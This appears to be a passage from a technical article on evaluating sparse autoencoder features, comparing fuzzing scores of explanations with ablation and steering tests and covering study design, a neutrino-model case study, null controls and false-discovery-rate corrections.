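Guo and colleagues did not test explanations or fuzzing, so applying their conclusion to fuzzing is an inference. It is a small step, because fuzzing uses even less information than the statistics they studied. A fuzzing score depends on the passages, the feature's activations and the scorer's answers, none of which involve the layers after the feature. Even if the theorem's conditions are not met, replacing all the later layers would leave every fuzzing score unchanged but could completely change the effects of ablation and steering.

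A high fuzzing score doesn't guarantee a causal effect. But the later layers of a trained model developed alongside the states they receive, so features with clear inputs could still tend to have clear effects. Measured correlations between fuzzing scores and causal test results so far range from slightly negative across features at layer 32 to weakly positive across autoencoders.

### Four combinations

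The table sorts the possible results by whether the fuzzing score is high and whether a causal test finds a clear effect.

| Fuzzing | Causal effect | Example | Likely causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Clear | A late-layer feature for a single word or word piece, such as "al" in "et al." | The feature promotes the same word that activates it |
| High | Absent | The feature for "primary", if one measures only the word "primary" | The model doesn't use the feature, other features carry the same information, or the test measures the wrong thing |
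| Low | Clear | The feature that promotes words about reputation | The effect is simple but the activating text is not, or the scorer can't apply the explanation |
| Low | Absent | Random directions | There is no pattern to describe, or both tests are too weak to find it |

The placement of these cases by fuzzing score is partly a guess. Nobody has published fuzzing scores for the "al" and "primary" features, but explanations that name a single word should be easy for a scorer to use. The random directions are the best documented case, since untrained autoencoders did poorly on both fuzzing and intervention scoring.

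Fuzzing scores and causal tests are most likely to agree on single-token features, because the same few words can describe both the input that activates the feature and the feature's effect. Cho and colleagues' ablations produced the expected drop in most layers, but the drop was often tiny and partly followed from how they selected the features. A high fuzzing score and a statistically significant ablation result can therefore support the same explanation of a feature without showing that the feature matters much.

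Fuzzing scores and causal tests can disagree even for features tied to one word, because a feature can be active on a word without promoting it. For example, steering with the features for "primary" and "contact" produces the word that follows each one.

**A high fuzzing score with no causal effect** is expected when a model encodes information without using it. The top-ranked feature in the "Turkish" example may fit this pattern, since it varied with the task but ablating it had almost no effect. Guo and colleagues don't report an explanation for the feature, so its fuzzing score is unknown. Redundant features can also show this pattern, even though the model uses the information they carry.

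When the fuzzing score is **low** and the causal effect is **clear**, the result depends on the explanation as much as on the feature. In the project by Parkhamchuk and Payne, a human expert's explanation of one feature's effect scored far lower on detection than Delphi's explanation of its inputs. Switching explanations could move such a feature to another row of the table without changing the model. Other output features may have no short description of their inputs, in which case every explanation will score poorly.

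**Low and absent.** Features that do poorly on both tests may still be important, because both tests favour patterns that fit into a short phrase. Some of the features that influence attention, described in the previous section, might score poorly on both fuzzing and intervention scoring. Ablating one could still cause large errors, so the kind of causal test matters as much as the result.

### Real disagreement and measurement error

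Fuzzing and a causal test truly disagree only if both results are correct. Otherwise, the disagreement disappears once the faulty test is corrected. One feature from the study by Gur-Arieh and colleagues is active on text about business competition and promotes words about war. An explanation that mentions only business competition correctly describes when the feature is active but wrongly describes its effect, and better measurements would not change that.

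Fuzzing can give a vague explanation a high score if the negatives are easy, or a good explanation a low score if the scorer is weak. Detection scores, harder negatives and a second scorer can reveal these problems.

A common error in causal tests is to steer with the wrong strength. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) measured how much strength different features need. They chose features that were more active on safety-related prompts than on neutral ones and that had passed a basic check that they affected the output. They then raised the steering coefficient step by step, up to 20, and recorded the lowest value at which the model's refusal rate on 100 prompts rose by at least ten percentage points.

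At layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, 23 of the 100 features reached this threshold at a coefficient of 2, another 39 needed 3, and 25 more needed 5. A study that used only a coefficient of 2 would have missed most of the features that could produce the effect. At layer 36 of Gemma 2 9B, 46 of 100 features did not reach the threshold at any strength. But refusals dropped substantially when Khan and colleagues subtracted these features, so the features did affect the model's behavior.

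These thresholds are probably too high, because the researchers detected refusals by keywords and caught only 57.5% of them. Raising the coefficient does not always help, since at layer 20 they had to discard about 24% of the outputs as incoherent.

Khan and colleagues also found that features whose decoder directions had many close neighbours tended to need a smaller steering coefficient. The rank correlation between neighbour density and the required coefficient was −0.29 at layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and −0.55 at layer 20 of the 9B model, but it disappeared in the deepest layer they tested in the 2B model. They suggest this is because steering with one feature also moves the state along its neighbours' directions. If two directions have unit length and a cosine similarity of 0.4, adding 5 times one of them also moves the state by 2 along the other.

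A feature can seem to have a clear effect that partly comes from similar features. Intervention scoring at equal KL divergence makes features more comparable in strength, but it does not separate a feature's own effect from theirs.

Random error also weakens any correlation between the two tests. If the errors are independent, the expected correlation is

$$r_{observed} = r_{true}\sqrt{R_f\,R_c}$$

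where $R_f$ and $R_c$ are the reliabilities of the fuzzing score and the causal score. A reliability is the share of the variation between features that is not noise. For fuzzing it is high. With a standard error of about 0.03 and the middle half of the scores between 0.69 and 0.87, sampling noise accounts for only about 5% of the variation, so $R_f$ is about 0.95. Causal scores based on a few generated tokens are noisier. If $R_c$ were 0.3, a true correlation of 0.5 would look like 0.27.

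Noise of this kind shrinks a correlation but doesn't reverse it. If the negative correlation at layer 32 is real, it must have another cause, such as a group of output features with simple effects but complicated inputs. But Paulo and colleagues call the correlation slight and give no confidence interval for it, so the true value might be zero or weakly positive.

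## How can one study combine the two tests?

None of the studies in the earlier sections tested one explanation with all four of hard negatives, ablation, steering and a second autoencoder. A study that does so needs new text at each stage, because text that was used to choose an explanation or a feature will make that choice look better than it is in a later test.

### A design in six steps

Suppose a feature's explanation is "words for going back". The researchers first divide their text into three parts, keeping each document within a single part because passages from one article share names and phrases.

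1. State the claim and the result that would refute it. For the effect claim, the prediction could be that steering with the feature produces more words for going back than steering with a matched control does. Without a prediction, almost any change in the output could count as a success afterwards. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that claims about a model's internals must be falsifiable. They point out that many interventions affect several behaviours at once, or work on one input and fail on a similar one. The plan should also be hard to change later. In *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), a study of how models explain their own answers, the software refuses to repeat a finished run on the test data and closes after three planned runs.

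2. Write the explanation from the first part of the text, so that every later test uses passages that the explainer has not read.

3. Score the explanation on the second part, using both fuzzing and detection with hard negatives. *SAEBench* (2025), a widely used set of autoencoder tests, scores each explanation on four activating sequences and ten random ones, without hard negatives. Lee and colleagues give an example of what random text can miss. If every doctor in the data is a man, "doctors" and "men" describe a unit's activity equally well, and only text about other men can separate them. The negatives also need the same format as the positives. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) investigates cues in the test data that could give away the answer without the explanation. It did not find that they distort the ranking of explanations, but that check covered only 49 features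 of one autoencoder.

4. Ablate and steer on the third part. The controls must be active at the same positions and receive edits of similar size, or the comparison will favour the tested feature. Li chose ablation because it has no strength to tune. Steering does, so the researchers should fix a rule in advance, such as a set KL divergence from the ordinary prediction. Otherwise they could try ten strengths and report the best one. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) similarly keeps its ablation and steering tests on data that it used for no fitting or tuning.

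5. Test whether the effect fits the wording from step 2. The output-based test described earlier does this, with a judge choosing which steered texts fit the explanation. This step prevents a large but unrelated change from counting as support.

6. Repeat the tests with an autoencoder trained from another seed, applying the same explanation to the matching feature. An effect that disappears may depend on how one autoencoder happened to divide up the state.

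The order matters less for the use claim, which needs no steering, but the splits and controls matter for all three claims.

### Thirteen candidates from a neutrino model

*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues, 2026) follows a similar plan with a physics model instead of a language model. IceCube, a detector in the Antarctic ice, records flashes of light caused by neutrinos. PolarBERT, the model under study, takes the light pulses from one event, summarises them in 256 numbers, and predicts the direction the neutrino came from. An autoencoder splits the summary into 1,024 features.

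The researchers divided about a million simulated events, using 75% to train the autoencoder, 10% to check its reconstructions, 7% to find candidate features, 6% to confirm them and 2% for interventions. They defined concepts by measurements instead of written explanations. For example, an event is "clean" if less than 5% of its pulses and less than 5% of its charge carry a flag indicating that noise is more likely. This removes the doubt about which examples fit that can arise with a written explanation such as "words for going back".

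A feature then had to pass three tests:

- For *association*, its activation had to separate events with the concept from events without it, with an AUROC of at least 0.75 for a main candidate.
- For *selectivity*, it had to keep separating them after the researchers matched the events on brightness, number of pulses and direction. They kept a weaker feature as secondary if it passed this test but missed the first cut-off.
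- For *causal relevance*, removing it had to change the model's output by more than a fixed minimum and by clearly more than removing 20 controls that were active about equally often.

The table follows the features for the two main concepts, clean events and events dominated by flagged pulses.

| Stage | Features |
|---|---:|
| All features in the autoencoder | 1,024 |
| Leading candidates by association | 13 |
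| Kept after the selectivity test | 3 (2 main, 1 secondary) |
| Changed the predicted direction when removed | 0 |

One rejected candidate shows what the selectivity test adds. Clean events were 15.2 times as common among its strongest 1% of activations as in the data overall, nearly the same as the best feature's 15.4. But over all activations, in the strictest matched comparison, its AUROC fell to 0.51, which is about chance. A researcher who looked only at the strongest activations could easily have given both features the same explanation.

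The best feature is most active on bright, clean events. Removing it increased the error of the predicted direction by 0.034°, compared with 0.024° for the controls. Replacing the whole summary with its average changed the predicted direction by 56°, so the test could detect large effects.

The researchers then trained a second output on the same frozen summary to predict the size of the direction error. Removing the bright-clean feature raised this predicted error by about 36% (strictly, one plus the error in degrees). The main feature for flagged pulses also passed the causal test, with a smaller effect. Since only the output had changed, and not the features, a claim about whether the model uses a feature has to specify the output. An ablation with one output is not enough to conclude that the model doesn't use a feature.

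Requiring features to pass one test before the next is a good way to find those that pass both, but it can miss others that the model uses. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues intervened on one feature that had failed the selectivity test, because its average activation rose with brightness. Removing it raised the direction error by 13.5°, a large effect that they would have missed if they had intervened only on the three accepted features.

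The two main features replicated to different degrees in three more autoencoders trained from other seeds. The bright-clean feature had a counterpart in all three, and removing the counterpart always raised the predicted error, though one counterpart failed a matched comparison. The feature for flagged pulses passed every matched comparison only in the original autoencoder. It had no counterpart in one of the new autoencoders, and its counterparts in the other two had effects below the minimum.

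### Rejecting every null is not enough

A common way to check a test is to give it *nulls*, candidates that should fail, such as random directions. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) examined what this check does not establish. The researchers trained autoencoders on two layers of each of two Pythia models. They used 60% of 1,200 sequences from Wikipedia articles to train the autoencoders, 20% to assign concepts and 20% to run interventions.

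A feature's concept was the next token whose frequency rose by the largest factor when the feature was active. A feature passed this *enrichment* test if the token was more than four times as common as usual. All 16 nulls failed, but they were easy to reject. None scored above 1.2, while the real features that some of them imitated scored 137 to 187.

The researchers then took the 150 most enriched features in each of the four layers and ablated them on the third split. If C is the set of positions where the concept token comes next, the test compares how much the ablation raises the model's prediction loss L at those positions and elsewhere:

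$$S = \frac{\Delta L_C - \Delta L_{\text{elsewhere}}}{\text{standard error of the difference}}$$

A feature passed if S exceeded 1.96 and the loss on the concept rose. Each feature had up to three controls from the same layer, with similar activity but a different concept. The researchers tested these controls on the original feature's token.

Of the 600 features, 191 had too few examples of their token in the third split, and four had no suitable control. Of the remaining 405, 183 (45%) passed the ablation test, compared with 0.5% of controls. Enrichment is therefore informative about a feature's effect, but more than half of the enriched features tested by ablation failed.

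Some of those failures may reflect flaws in the ablation test. When the researchers instead activated features where they had been inactive, 100 of the 222 failures passed, although this test had no matched controls. That leaves 30% with support from neither test. To check the ablation test, the researchers also ablated directions they had computed from gradients to affect the right token. The test detected 90% of these in the smaller model. In one layer of the larger model, 93% of them had the wrong relative effect, so the check doesn't show that the ablation test is reliable there.

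For 118 of the 191 untestable features, the token was the "send" in "Townsend", which occurred 140 times in one article in the second split and never in the third. If the researchers had divided the text by passage rather than by document, many of these features might have passed because of that one article.

The researchers published their analysis plan before the first run with matched controls, but made seven changes after seeing the result, including the three-way split. The first run gave 46% for the features and 7% for the controls, so the main finding doesn't depend on the changes. However, counting features with too few examples as failures lowers the 45% to 31%.

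### Thousands of tests at once

If none of the 405 features had a specific effect, about 10 would still have exceeded 1.96 by chance. The problem grows with the size of the autoencoder. Suppose that an autoencoder has 16,384 features, none of which has any effect, and a researcher tests each one and accepts those with p below 0.05. The expected number of false positives is

$$16{,}384 \times 0.05 \approx 819$$

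The simplest remedy, the *Bonferroni correction*, limits the chance of even one false positive by dividing the cut-off by the number of tests. Here it requires p below 0.000003, so it would miss many real effects. The *Benjamini–Hochberg correction*, from 1995, instead limits the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of accepted features that are false positives. As *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) notes, this is much less strict, which suits exploratory work with many tests.

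To apply it to m features at a rate q, sort the p-values from smallest to largest and find the largest k for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q$$

The study then accepts the first k features. With m = 16,384 and q = 0.1, if the largest such k is 200, the cut-off is 0.00122. Even if no feature had an effect, about 20 p-values would fall below this cut-off by chance, which is a tenth of the 200 accepted. The guarantee holds if the tests are independent, and for some kinds of positive dependence.

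A few controls per feature can't produce p-values small enough to pass the correction. With 20 controls, even a feature whose effect is larger than all of theirs gets a p-value of 1/21, or about 0.05. Passing the cut-off of 0.00122 would take at least 819 controls per feature. A shortlist of 100 features, chosen on separate text, is easier to test because the correction then covers only 100 tests.

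Correcting for chance also doesn't ensure that a test measures the right thing. In the "Turkish" example from Guo and colleagues, the method that ranked an almost inert feature first had already applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. The feature's association with the output may well have been real. A tiny but consistent logit drop also counts as a true discovery by this standard, so a study should set a minimum effect size too, as the neutrino study did.

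### Knockoffs

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) uses a different method, knockoffs, to control the false discovery rate. A *knockoff* is an artificial copy of a feature that correlates with the other features in the same way but has no information about the outcome beyond what the real features contain. If a real feature predicts the outcome no better than its knockoff, there is little reason to accept the feature.

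Enkhbayar looked for features of Pythia-70M that predict whether a movie review is positive, using 4,096 sentences. The method needs more examples than features, so Enkhbayar kept only the 512 most active of 32,768 features. A classifier then received the real features and their knockoffs together. Each feature's score is the size of its weight minus the size of its knockoff's weight:

$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|$$

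For a feature with nothing to add, W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of features below −t therefore estimates how many useless features lie above t. The method picks the smallest t for which

$$\frac{1 + \#\{W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{W_j \ge t\}} \le q$$

With q = 0.1, the threshold was 0.158 and 129 features passed. By the formula, at most 11 can have scored below −0.158.

The guarantee requires knockoffs that match the true distribution of the features. Enkhbayar drew them from a bell-shaped distribution, but autoencoder activations are never negative and usually zero, so the real false discovery rate could be above 10%. A feature can also fail because it carries the same information as another feature, so Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75% of the features are noise or spurious doesn't follow.

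Even with perfect knockoffs, the method would control only false claims that a feature is associated with a label, here the sentiment of a review. It doesn't show that the model uses the feature, and it involves no explanation to test. In the six-step design, knockoffs could help choose features before step 4, but they can't replace any of the interventions.

### What to run on every feature

Fuzzing costs about a cent per feature, so it can cover a whole autoencoder. A cheaper method from Paulo and Belrose uses a small embedding model to compare activating passages with each other, without an explanation. Its scores correlated with fuzzing scores at only 0.46 across 56 features, so it is better suited to a first look than to replacing fuzzing. The logit lens and gradient estimates also take little enough compute to run on every feature.

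Real ablations with controls take much more compute. Testing one feature and 20 controls on 100 prompts requires 2,100 runs of the model. A shortlist of 100 features would therefore need 210,000 runs, and all 16,384 features would need about 34 million. Steering also requires generating text and using a judge to evaluate it, and human checks take even more work.

The best shortlist depends on the study's question. Someone who needs features for steering can start with those that have the largest gradient estimates, though this will miss some redundant features. Researchers who want to know whether fuzzing predicts causal effects should draw features at random from low, middle and high fuzzing scores, because a shortlist of only high-scoring features would leave out any that have a poor explanation but a clear effect.

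Training a second autoencoder takes the same amount of compute however many features it will check. If a public collection already has another autoencoder for the same layer, the researchers can start with that one, although a failure to replicate is harder to interpret when the two differ in design or width. They then need to repeat the interventions only for features that passed the first time, plus a few that failed, to see whether those failures replicate too.
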